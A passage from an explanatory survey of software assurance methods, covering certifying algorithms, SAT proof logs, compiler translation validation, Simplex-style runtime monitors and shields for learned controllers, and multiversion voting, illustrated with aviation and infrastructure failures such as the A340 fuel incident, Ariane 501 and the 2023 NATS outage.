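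This checker is a short loop that calls the program and a shuffling routine. But Blum and Kannan's theory also allows long and complicated checkers, which they assume to be correct. McConnell and colleagues require the checker to be simple, and they require the program to supply a witness that makes the check easy.

### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm returns a witness with every answer, which is an easily checked proof that the answer is correct. McConnell and colleagues trace their interest in the idea to a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms. In 1991 its developers added a program that decides whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a network that the program had classified as non-planar. The published algorithm was correct, but the developers had made a mistake in implementing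 it, which took them several days to find.

| Answer | Witness | Check |
|---|---|---|
| This list is sorted | The original position of each element | The elements are in order, match the input, and use each position once |
| This network is planar | The order of the lines around each node | Nodes + regions = lines + 2, if the network is connected |
| This network is not planar | A part of it with one of two forbidden shapes | Trace the paths that make up the shape |
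| These are the shortest distances from s | The last step of a shortest path to each node | No step offers a shortcut, and each listed step accounts for its distance |

LEDA's planarity program has 900 lines, and its two checkers have 130 lines in total. Another program, which pairs up as many nodes of a network as possible, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Users only need to understand why a network that contains a forbidden shape cannot be planar. They don't need the theorem that every non-planar network contains such a shape, which is hard to prove.

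*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that a wrong output goes unnoticed only if the checker also misses it. LEDA's developers originally relied on the checkers being too simple to get wrong. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) replaces this judgement with a method for proving the checkers correct.

### Proof logs from SAT solvers

A SAT solver searches for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. Engineers often write the formula so that a solution would describe a fault in their design, and the answer they hope for is "unsatisfiable", meaning that no solution exists. If the solver finds a solution, anyone can substitute the values and check it. To support the answer "unsatisfiable", the solver has to supply a log of its reasoning. Philipp gives an example with four conditions:

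1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The log needs only two more lines:

5. x (from 1 and 2)
6. contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4)

To check line 5, the checker sets x to false. Condition 1 then requires y to be true, which violates condition 2, so x must be true. To check line 6, the checker uses line 5 to set x to true. Condition 3 then requires y to be true, which violates condition 4.

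The references in brackets keep the checker simple. Without them, a checker may have to find thousands of forced values to confirm a single line. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues introduced LRAT, a log format that includes these references, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016). The central function of their checker takes about 20 lines of Coq, not counting helper functions and some proof details. They proved that if the checker accepts any log for a formula, the formula is unsatisfiable, so a mistake in the tool that adds the references cannot make the checker accept a wrong result.

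SAT solvers that have been proved correct are much slower than ordinary ones, according to *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), because ordinary solvers rely on low-level optimisations that are extremely hard to prove correct. The paper's proved checker confirmed a 200-terabyte log for a mathematical problem. For *Happy Ending* (2024), which settled a question in geometry, the solver sent its log straight to a proved checker as the solver ran, which added little time and avoided storing the log.

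These checks are worthwhile. Philipp's project found four solvers that wrongly reported "unsatisfiable", including z3, which the Rust verifier Verus relies on. A fifth solver produced valid proofs, but about a different problem from the one it was given. The project also found faults in three proof checkers, so even a small checker needs a correctness proof. The project's own LRAT checker, which has been proved correct, was as fast as the best unproved one on a single thread and faster on eight.

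### Translation validation of compilers

Engineers can also check a compiler's output through translation validation, in which a checker compares the source program with the compiled one after every compilation. The evidence is a relation between the states of the two programs. The compiler may supply this relation, or the checker may try to work it out.

For example, suppose the shutdown program's source code calculates the limit as 200 × 10 and compares the reading with the result. The compiler replaces the calculation with the number 2,000. The evidence is that both programs hold the same reading when they reach the comparison, and the source program's limit is 2,000. The checker confirms that the two programs start in matching states, and that a step from matching states leads to matching states with the same outputs. By induction, the programs behave alike on every input. A proof of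 the source program therefore applies to the compiled program too, and the engineers can repeat the check automatically whenever they recompile.

Namjoshi and Zuck report that a full proof of one compiler transformation of about 1,000 lines took 10,000 lines of Coq and more than a year of an expert's time. Making the transformation produce evidence for each result took 200 extra lines and three weeks. Nokia's *Self Certifying Compilers* (2019) estimates that the code people must trust shrinks from a few million lines to a few thousand.

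Monniaux and Boulmé quote seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, who prefers translation validation of the ordinary compiler gcc to using the proved compiler CompCert, because CompCert's proof may interpret C differently from seL4's proofs. CompCert uses unproved code for some difficult choices, such as which values to keep in the processor's registers, and can check the results. It abandons some searches after a trillion steps, so its developers don't have to prove that those searches always finish.

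No checker can recognise every correct translation, because whether two arbitrary programs behave alike is undecidable. Rejecting a correct translation does little harm, since the engineers can switch off the optimisation and compile again.

### Assertions and proof-carrying code

The simplest run-time check is an assertion, a condition in the code that should always be true. It needs no separate evidence. The shutdown program could assert that L is 2,000 before each comparison, which would catch the error if a network card had overwritten L. But most assertions check only part of what a correct answer requires, and programmers sometimes switch them off in the installed version to make it run faster.

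Proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, uses evidence about a whole program. The computer that will run the program sets a safety policy, for instance that the program must not access other programs' memory. The program's untrusted supplier attaches a proof that it obeys the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The computer needs a proof checker and code that works out what the proof must establish, but it needs no further checks while the program runs. The proofs that users can supply with small programs for the Linux kernel follow the same idea. Like a no-crash theorem, the policy usually requires much less than full correctness.

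### When to check answers instead of proving the program

Checking answers is a good alternative to a full proof if an answer is easier to check than to compute, there is time to check it before anyone acts on it, and there is a safe response if it fails the check. Producing the evidence needed for the check also takes time. McConnell and colleagues report that this makes planarity testing 2 to 10 times slower but adds almost no time for some other network problems.

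The original shutdown program doesn't meet the first condition, because the only way to check whether a reading is above L is to repeat the comparison. The engineers may as well prove the program correct.

Now suppose the plant adds a planning program that searches for the most productive burner settings for the next minute. It may compare thousands of schedules using methods that would be very hard to prove correct. It could even be a neural network. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) discusses AI systems that return certificates with their results. The checker takes the schedule the planner chose, calculates the temperature at 600 moments during that minute, and accepts the schedule only if every temperature is below the limit. The check is quick and fairly easy to prove correct, but it relies on a model of how the vessel heats up.

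Suppose the cooling then fails, and the planner returns a schedule that would take the vessel past the limit in 20 seconds. The checker rejects it, but the burner is still on and the vessel is getting hotter. Rerunning the planner may not help, because a design fault will probably produce the same schedule from the same readings. If the planner has crashed, it won't return a schedule to check.

The engineers therefore need a timer and a rule that cuts off the fuel when no accepted schedule is in force. They must prove the timer, the rule and the checker correct, but they don't need to prove the planner correct.

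Shutting down after every rejection would be safe but impractical. At ten schedules a second, the planner produces 864,000 a day, so if the checker rejected only 1 in 10,000, the plant would stop about 86 times a day. The plant can instead keep following the last accepted schedule while the planner computes a new one, and shut down if that schedule runs out. This is safe only while the heating model is right, so the original comparison with L should stay in place. An aircraft in flight cannot switch off its controls, so it needs another program that can take over.

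Namjoshi and Zuck list programs that run indefinitely, such as control programs, as an open problem for this approach. The planner could return a series of schedules that each pass the check but together switch the burner on and off until the valve wears out. To catch this, the engineers also have to check the plant's behaviour over time.

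## Monitoring a running system and switching to a simple backup

While the burner planner runs, a monitor can read the plant's temperature and valve positions and hand control to a simpler backup program when the plant gets too close to danger. The backup could hold the burner at a low flame that cannot overheat the vessel. The plant then keeps running, and the original shutdown program remains as a last resort.

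Engineers build such a system in five steps, shown here with invented figures for the plant:

| Step | On the plant |
|---|---|
| Choose the property | The vessel stays below 200 degrees |
| Generate or prove the monitor | Prove that a short program switches whenever the temperature reaches a set point |
| Decide when it must act | At 194 degrees |
| Supply a backup controller | A fixed low flame |
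| Test the switch | Make the planner demand full power at 193 degrees and record the highest temperature |

The switching point is 194 degrees because the vessel keeps heating for a while after the monitor acts. Suppose it heats by at most 2 degrees a second at full power. The monitor reads the temperature every 0.1 seconds and the valve takes 0.4 seconds to move, so the temperature can rise by 1 degree in that time. Heat stored in the burner adds another 5 degrees. A slower valve or a hotter burner would need a lower switching point, so the engineers have to choose the monitor and the backup together.

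### The Simplex architecture

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and introduces it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting method correct but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, without letting it change, add or delete any, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The system always sorts correctly, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

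Often there is no way to check whether a controller's command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. If a simple backup controller could still recover from that state, the command goes through, even if it looks odd. Otherwise the backup takes over. Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture.

Sha's main example from industry is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight-control software. The normal controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

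The unproved part can also be a person. After surgery, some patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button on a pump. Nobody can prove that a patient will press it sensibly, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

Sha lists three properties to verify. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one or the switch, the simple component must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the engineers have decided to guard against. On the plant, the planner must not be able to overwrite the number 194 or occupy the processor so long that the monitor misses its scheduled run. Putting the monitor on its own computer is probably the easiest way to prevent both.

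### When the backup must take over

The switching rule is easiest to derive for a car approaching an obstacle. The backup is full braking, which slows the car at b m/s². The complex controller may do anything, but the car cannot accelerate at more than a m/s². The monitor decides every T seconds whether the complex controller may continue.

In the worst case, the car accelerates for the whole of the next period. Starting at speed v, it covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches the speed v + aT. Braking from there to a standstill takes another (v + aT)²/(2b), which expands to:

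v²/(2b) + (a/b)(aT²/2 + vT)

Adding the two distances gives the gap that the car needs before the monitor can let the complex controller continue:

distance ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT)

With v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s², a = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the gap is 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or about 42.8 metres. Braking from the current speed accounts for 40 metres of this and the delay for the rest. If the monitor ran only once a second, the gap would have to be 69.4 metres.

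*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves this rule for a robot in the theorem prover KeYmaera, using a strict inequality so that the robot stops before touching the obstacle. The invariant is that the gap exceeds the braking distance v²/(2b). Braking preserves it because the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, and the monitor allows acceleration only if the invariant will still hold at the monitor's next decision. The proof covers all permitted speeds, braking strengths and delays, as well as curved paths.

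If the obstacle can move, the gap must also include its top speed multiplied by the time the car takes to stop. In the example, the car takes 4.14 seconds to stop, so a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s adds 6.2 metres, for a total of about 49 metres. The guarantee is also weaker. The car will be stationary in any collision, but the pedestrian can still walk into it.

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, prove a general rule for drones whose main controller is a black box, such as a neural network. To apply it, engineers have to prove three things:

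1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's test passes there or the backup can safely take over.
2. Until the monitor's next test, the system stays safe whatever the main controller does within its physical limits. If that test fails, the backup can still take over.
3. Once the backup takes over, it keeps the system safe.

In one example, two drones fly towards each other and the backup moves one of them sideways. Suppose they must stay 50 metres apart, each flies at up to 20 m/s, and the backup accelerates sideways at 4 m/s². Moving 50 metres sideways takes 5 seconds. If the monitor checks every half second, the drones can approach each other for 5.5 seconds at a combined 40 m/s, which closes the gap by 220 metres. The backup must therefore take over when they are 50 + 220 = 270 metres apart.

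The main controller can resume control once the drones have passed each other and are 50 metres apart. Slagel and colleagues have a separate rule for returning control, which also requires a proof that the monitor's test passes again whenever the backup hands control back. On the plant, returning control at 193.9 degrees would make the system switch back and forth between the two controllers, so the engineers might wait until the vessel has cooled to 185.

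### Deriving a monitor from a proof

A hand-written monitor can easily leave out a condition that the proof needs. The ModelPlex method derives monitors from a proved model. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) explain it in *ModelPlex* using the example of a water tank that must not overflow and a controller that sets the flow into it.

The monitor has to detect a departure from the model before the water rises above the maximum level m and before the proof's invariant becomes false. If it only checked whether the water was above m, the tank would already have overflowed when the alarm went off. Checking only the invariant would also be too late, because the proof no longer guarantees safety once the invariant is false.

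ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. In the table, x is the current level and T is the longest time between two decisions.

| Monitor | What it checks | In the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | The proved model allows the command | The inflow is at most (m − x)/T |
| Model monitor | The model can explain the change since the last reading | The level has risen by the inflow multiplied by the elapsed time |
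| Prediction monitor | The next state will be safe even if the physics differs from the model by a stated amount | The level will stay below m despite a limited extra inflow |

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 99.95, and T is 0.1 seconds. The controller monitor allows an inflow of up to 0.5 litres a second. If a leaking valve could add another 0.2, the prediction monitor would allow only 0.3. The model monitor would detect the leak from the readings, but perhaps only after the tank had overflowed. It also needs some tolerance, since real water levels never match the model exactly.

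To derive the model monitor, the theorem prover starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous readings to the current ones. This statement is hard to evaluate directly because the model contains loops, arbitrary choices and differential equations. The prover therefore replaces it, one proved step at a time, with an arithmetic formula that is equivalent or stricter. The prover does this once, before installation, so the running monitor only has to insert the latest readings into the formula.

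According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors, unlike Simplex monitors, come with proofs and check the physics as well as the controller. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors show only part of their state. No version can guarantee safety if there is no limit on how far the real system may differ from the model.

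### Watching the proof's assumptions

The braking rule assumes that the car can slow down by 5 m/s every second. If wet ground reduces this to 4, the car needs a gap of 53 metres. A monitor that still uses 5 would allow the car to accelerate with only 42.8 metres left, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h.

The monitor must therefore also check the assumption about braking. With full brakes, the car should lose 0.5 m/s every tenth of a second, so a loss of only 0.4 m/s shows that the assumption is false. But the car may not brake fully until it is already too close. The engineers need earlier evidence, for example from a rain sensor or a brief brake test, or they can always assume a deceleration of 4 m/s² and accept a longer gap on dry roads.

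In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) recommends taking such checks from the argument that a system is safe. If engineers write the argument as a theorem, its assumptions are explicit, and monitors can check some of them. A false assumption may not matter in the current situation, so the response can range from recording the event to starting a repair. The list of assumptions for the shutdown program would give monitors for the time between passes, the stored value of L and the freshness of the readings.

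Some assumptions cannot be checked by a run-time monitor. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was receiving essentially random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart program assumed that at most one would be. Rushby points out that the system could not have checked this assumption directly, because a faulty component is not always detectable.

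For such cases, Rushby instead suggests a monitor that compares the program's behaviour in operation with its behaviour during testing. A model of normal behaviour derived from the code would be of little use because it would include any mistakes in it. Thoroughly tested programs provide a better model because engineers fix the failures they see in tests. But unusual behaviour may only mean that nobody tested that situation, so the monitor should often just record it.

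### Choosing the wrong property

A monitor can enforce only requirements that something bad never happens. It cannot enforce "the pumps will eventually move the fuel", because however long the pumps have been idle, they might still start later. Adding a deadline solves this, as in Rushby's example that the fuel pumps should run at least once an hour.

Rushby also sees little benefit in monitoring the detailed requirements of individual software units. Certified software usually meets these requirements, and may still meet them when the aircraft is in danger. The monitored properties should come from the analysis of what could endanger the whole system.

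The fuel pump example comes from an emergency in February 2005, when an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine after about 11 hours because the tank feeding it was empty. A few minutes later a second engine began to fail, but it recovered when the pilots opened the valves connecting the tanks. They landed in Amsterdam on three engines. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the centre tank and the trim tank in the tail had still held more than 11 tonnes of fuel.

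Two computers controlled the fuel system, one in command and the other on standby. According to the AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), the one in command probably lost its connections to the valves and to the warning system about three hours after take-off. It went on calculating correctly which valves should open. An internal check should have shut it down when the fuel ran low, but a software error prevented this. The pilots therefore saw none of these warnings:

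| Time (UTC) | Fuel in the tank feeding the first engine | Missing warning |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | Fuel is not arriving from the centre tank |
| 21:14 | 14,000 kg | The same |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | Fuel is not arriving from the trim tank |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Fuel is not arriving from the outer tank |
| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low fuel |
| About 03:30 | Empty | (The engine ran down) |

A separate unit also provided a backup low-fuel signal. But the designers had programmed the warning system to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed, and at least one still appeared to be working. Low fuel was a sensible condition to monitor and the measurement was available, but the warning depended on whether the system it was supposed to check appeared to be working. The AAIB recommended that Airbus review the logic so that the backup signal would always trigger a warning.

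A monitor using Rushby's hourly rule would have raised an alarm at about 20:34, nearly seven hours before the engine stopped, if it had measured whether the pumps were running, but not if it had only read the fuel computer's commands. Without warnings, the pilots could not easily have noticed the problem themselves. They looked at the fuel display six times after the transfers stopped, never for more than about 12 seconds, and the AAIB notes that automatic fuel transfers make it hard for pilots to know what a normal distribution looks like.

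On American Airlines Flight 903, in May 1997, a monitor acted when it should not have. The Airbus A300 stalled near West Palm Beach, rolled steeply from side to side and fell more than 3,000 feet. The computers behind its main flight displays treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of unreliable data. When the aircraft rolled faster than this, the computers reset and the displays disappeared for two to three seconds, according to the captain. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) quotes the first officer as saying this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

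The reset did not cause the stall, which the NTSB (1997) attributed mainly to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed. But the reset left the pilots with only their standby instruments during the recovery. The NTSB asked for a software change to prevent such resets during an upset. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, describes an aircraft other than the A300 whose displays also went blank during violent rolling, well before it reached the limits in the equipment's specification.

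The monitor was meant to detect faulty data. Normal flight generally stays within its limit of 40 degrees a second, but a real roll can exceed it. A second sensor could have helped to distinguish real rolls from faulty data. Showing the doubtful reading with a warning would also have done less harm than removing every reading.

### Weighing missed alarms against false ones

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how likely the danger is and on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the danger is real when the alarm sounds, M the cost of ignoring a real danger, and F the cost of acting needlessly. Acting is better when:

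p × M > (1 − p) × F

If a needless shutdown costs the plant $50,000 and an accident costs $50 million, the engineers should shut down whenever the probability of an accident is above about 1 in 1,000. On Flight 903, acting needlessly could have contributed to a crash, so the harm from a false alarm was much closer to the harm from a missed danger, and the monitor needed far stronger evidence before acting.

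The formula treats each alarm separately, but people also react to how often alarms occur. Suppose a sensor freezes dangerously once in ten years, while a steady temperature keeps the reading unchanged for ten minutes about once a month. The operators will see about 120 false alarms for every real one. The formula still justifies shutting down each time, but after a few years somebody may well disable the alarm. A better design would compare a frozen reading with a second sensor and shut the system down only if the two disagree.

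With two detectors, engineers also have to decide whether one alarm is enough. Suppose each detector misses 1 danger in 100 and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, independently of the other. If either can trigger the backup, the system misses 1 danger in 10,000 but gives a false alarm about every 500 days. If both must agree, false alarms fall to about one in a million days, but the system misses about 1 danger in 50. The AAIB's recommendation amounts to letting either detector raise the alarm, which suits a low-fuel warning because the pilots can check it before they act.

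### Whether certified software needs a monitor

Rushby acknowledges the obvious objection to monitoring, that certified software in a critical system should not fail. The objection is even stronger for software with a correctness proof. If a theorem already covers every input, a monitor that repeats the check seems to add only overhead and more code that can go wrong.

Rushby replies that certified systems have had serious software incidents, including on the 777 and the A340, and expects broken assumptions to be the main cause of future ones. Conventional methods work well enough that accidents are rare in situations designers anticipated, so unexpected situations, such as major structural damage, matter more. Software that tries to keep a damaged aircraft flying has to adapt, so engineers cannot verify all its behaviour in advance.

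This seems right for assumptions and physical measurements. A monitor that repeats the shutdown program's comparison with L helps only if the compiled code or the hardware is faulty. One that reads a second thermometer can also catch the stuck sensor.

The danger that a monitor will itself cause harm is harder to dismiss, and Rushby illustrates it with Flight 903. The proposed remedy is to choose responses by considering the whole aircraft, since resetting a component may seem sensible only when that component is considered alone. On the 777, for example, the autopilot could have switched to another source of air data. In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby adds that regulators might accept an unproved adaptive controller for an aircraft that would otherwise be lost, but would be extremely concerned about the mechanism that switches it on. It may be possible to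 certify a simple monitor, derived from the safety argument, to do the switching. The monitor may even be perfect, and that possibility matters when engineers combine the evidence into one failure rate.

### Monitors for learned controllers

Engineers can rarely prove much about a controller that learned its behaviour from data, so it is a natural candidate for Simplex. Early NASA flight tests show why they might want a backup. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes tests from 2006 to 2008 in which a neural network kept adapting in flight. When the control surfaces had faults, the results ranged from slightly better pitch control to occasional rolling oscillations involving the pilot's own corrections.

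Aviation engineers call the combination of a monitor and a backup run-time assurance. According to Ancel (2022), NASA's main requirements for using it in small drones are that the monitor must be independent of the autopilot, simpler than the autopilot, and developed to a higher standard of assurance. Ancel (2024) describes a flight-test system that runs the run-time assurance functions separately from an uncertified autopilot.

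Learned controllers now also fly aircraft with people on board. Aerospace America reports that in 2025 an AI system flew an F-16 through missile-evasion manoeuvres in California, with two crew members in the cockpit who were not controlling the aircraft.

The most detailed recent trial of run-time assurance also used a modified F-16. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested Guardrails, a system that supervises either a human pilot or an AI controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It calculates how close that path would come to any limit and checks that the path ends in a state known to be safe.

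Guardrails passes the pilot's commands through unchanged when the margin is large. As the margin shrinks, it mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre, until the backup has full control at the limit. Older systems that prevent F-16s from flying into the ground take over more abruptly, by rolling the wings level and pulling up. Singletary and colleagues argue that a gradual change lets a pilot or an AI controller fly close to the limits without disruptive interventions.

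The 14 test scenarios, flown in five flights, covered limits on acceleration, altitude and horizontal position. The aircraft stayed within the limits in all of them, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. The flights tested the switch directly, but 14 successes are weak evidence of reliability. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure probability was below about 19 percent.

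A human piloted these flights. In an earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a similar safety system supervised a neural network controller in a detailed simulation of the same aircraft. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and receives rewards for good results.

The monitor can be learned too. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) develops one for test flights of aircraft whose characteristics are uncertain, and evaluates it on a model of flight dynamics. Conformal methods use past or simulated runs to set the alarm threshold so that the monitor misses no more than a chosen share of dangers on similar runs. This is useful when nobody can write down a reliable switching rule, but the guarantee is statistical and depends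 on new flights resembling those runs.

In reinforcement learning, researchers often call the safety component a shield. It blocks or changes unsafe actions before they take effect, so it can protect the system while the controller is still learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes three approaches: shields that remove unsafe choices from a list of actions, shields that change a continuous command, such as a steering angle, to a safe value, and separate recovery policies that take over in risky situations.

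*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the first kind in a small simulated world with slippery ground beside lava. Before training, software calculates how likely each action is to land the agent in the lava, even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield then blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. For example, a threshold of 5 percent would rule out a step along the edge that carries a 10 percent risk of slipping in. The researchers compared several thresholds with unshielded training, averaging five runs for each.

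The software generates the shield's model directly from the simulated world, so the two should match. A real robot's model can't be generated this way. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns the model from the agent's experience. By default, the method updates the shield after every 1,000 attempts at the task and looks 100 steps ahead. It makes pessimistic assumptions where the data are inconclusive, but the early model may still be wrong. The experiments count unsafe attempts separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also learns how the system moves, but pairs the learned controller with simple linear backup policies, much as Simplex does.

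A shield can also cause a controller to learn unsafe behaviour. Suppose a car's controller chooses to accelerate towards an obstacle, but the shield brakes instead and the car stops safely. If the learning algorithm records that accelerating led to a safe stop, the controller will keep choosing to accelerate, and the car will crash if anyone removes the shield. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends that the part of the algorithm that judges actions should learn from the action the car actually took.

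## Running several copies or several versions

A Simplex backup takes control only when a monitor switches to it. Engineers can instead run several channels at once and choose the output by vote. Identical copies guard against random hardware faults, while versions written by separate teams are meant to guard against design faults as well.

### Majority voting

Suppose the plant has three sensors, each with its own shutdown computer, and a voter cuts off the fuel when at least two computers command it. Let p be the chance that a computer or its sensor fails on a demand. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or all three channels fail is:

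3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.001, this is about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for one computer. Voting also deals with the earlier problem with two detectors, where letting either one act caused false alarms and requiring both to agree meant missing dangers. If each of three detectors misses 1 danger in 100 and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, a two-out-of-three vote misses about 1 danger in 3,400 and gives a false alarm about once in 333,000 days.

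The voter can fail too. If it fails on 1 demand in 100,000, the whole system fails on about 13 demands in a million, and the voter causes 10 of those failures. Engineers therefore keep voters very simple or do without them. For example, three valves in series on a fuel line need no voter because closing any of them stops the fuel, but one faulty computer can then stop the plant.

Correct computers can also disagree. If two versions average the readings in a different order, rounding may leave one at 199.99 degrees and the other at 200.01, and with a 200-degree limit only the second will command a shutdown. Susan Brilliant, John Knight and Nancy Leveson called this the consistent comparison problem in 1989. In the plant, the next reading will probably bring the versions back into agreement. In a flight computer, the two versions may then follow different branches of the program, and the voter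 may exclude a channel that is working correctly.

Voting cannot catch an error that reaches every channel. If all three computers read the same sensor, stuck at 180, they will all report that the vessel is cool. Three separate sensors avoid this, unless they sit in the same corner of the vessel under the same layer of scale. If the requirements give the wrong limit, all three computers will apply it even if they work perfectly.

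### Copies that share a fault

The first Ariane 5 rocket, Flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one running as a standby, to measure its position and motion. The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, reported in July 1996 that both had shut down for the same reason.

The software in each unit converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Its programmers had written the code for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed much faster, so the value exceeded that limit and the conversion failed. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed within a fraction of a second. The main computer then interpreted the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung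 the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The conversion belonged to a routine that served no purpose after lift-off. The programmers had protected four of the seven variables at risk of overflowing. They left the other three unprotected to save processor time, because they believed those three could never overflow, which was true on Ariane 4. A correctness proof for every possible velocity would have failed at the conversion, but a proof that assumed Ariane 4's trajectory would have succeeded. The inquiry also criticised the decision to shut a unit down after a software error. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, when the standby is probably healthy, but here the standby was running the same code and measuring the same motion.

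Britain's air traffic control system failed in much the same way on 28 August 2023. According to reports by NATS, which runs the system, and by an independent panel for the Civil Aviation Authority, the cause was the flight plan of one aircraft travelling from Los Angeles to Paris. Its route included two navigation points abbreviated DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in France.

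The software had to extract the part of the route that crossed British airspace. The airline's plan did not list the point where the aircraft would leave that airspace, so the software looked for the next one, Deauville, but found Devils Lake first. This made the aircraft appear to leave British airspace before entering it, and the software stopped rather than pass possibly wrong data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped too, all in less than 20 seconds. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without this combination occurring.

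Stopping was a defensible response to data that might mislead a controller. But the system then processed no flight plans, and once the stored data ran out, staff had to enter plans by hand and restrict traffic. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. Setting the one plan aside for a person to examine would have been much better than stopping, and would have helped more than any number of extra copies.

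### The A320 recall

In the Airbus A320 recall of November 2025, a random hardware fault and a design fault seem to have combined. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, and several people went to hospital. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that about 6,000 aircraft might need a repair. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day, naming a malfunction of the elevator aileron computer as a possible contributing factor to the pitch-down.

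Reloading an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours, repaired most of the aircraft. If going back to older software removes the danger, the newer software must have affected whether a corrupted value could reach the control surfaces. Every aircraft with the newer version therefore had the same weakness, even though radiation strikes at random. A second computer ought to be good protection, because radiation would rarely hit two computers at once, but it helps only if something detects that the first is wrong. In this incident the autopilot stayed engaged throughout.

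The A320's designers had used different kinds of computer as well as copies. Dominique Brière and Pascal Traverse, who worked on the aircraft's controls, described in 1993 how a second type of computer can also move the elevators. It has a different manufacturer, processor and software. Inside each computer, one channel issues commands and another, with its own program, checks them. The value of these differences depends on how often separately written programs fail on the same input.

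### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

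Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average failure probability was about 0.0007. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
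| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, fewer than 130 inputs would have caused two or more to fail. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent with more than 99 percent confidence. Some programmers had made the same mistake, often in awkward geometric cases, such as three points on a line. Others had made different mistakes that happened to affect the same inputs.

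The same counts show that voting was still worthwhile. Across all 2,925 possible sets of three programs from the 27, at least two of the three failed on an average of about 37 inputs in a million. A single program failed on about 700, so voting was 19 times better. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million, more than 600 times better than a single program.

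Critics objected that the programmers were students and that the experiment did not follow the strict rules that advocates of the method recommend. Professionals with a clearer specification might well share fewer faults. But the experiment tested whether engineers can assume that versions fail independently, and one careful counterexample shows that they need evidence for it. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that writing several versions is still often worth the cost, because no known method improves a single program's reliability as much for the same money.

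### Why careful teams fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the result a year before Knight and Leveson published it. Some demands are harder than others, so even programs written by teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same ones.

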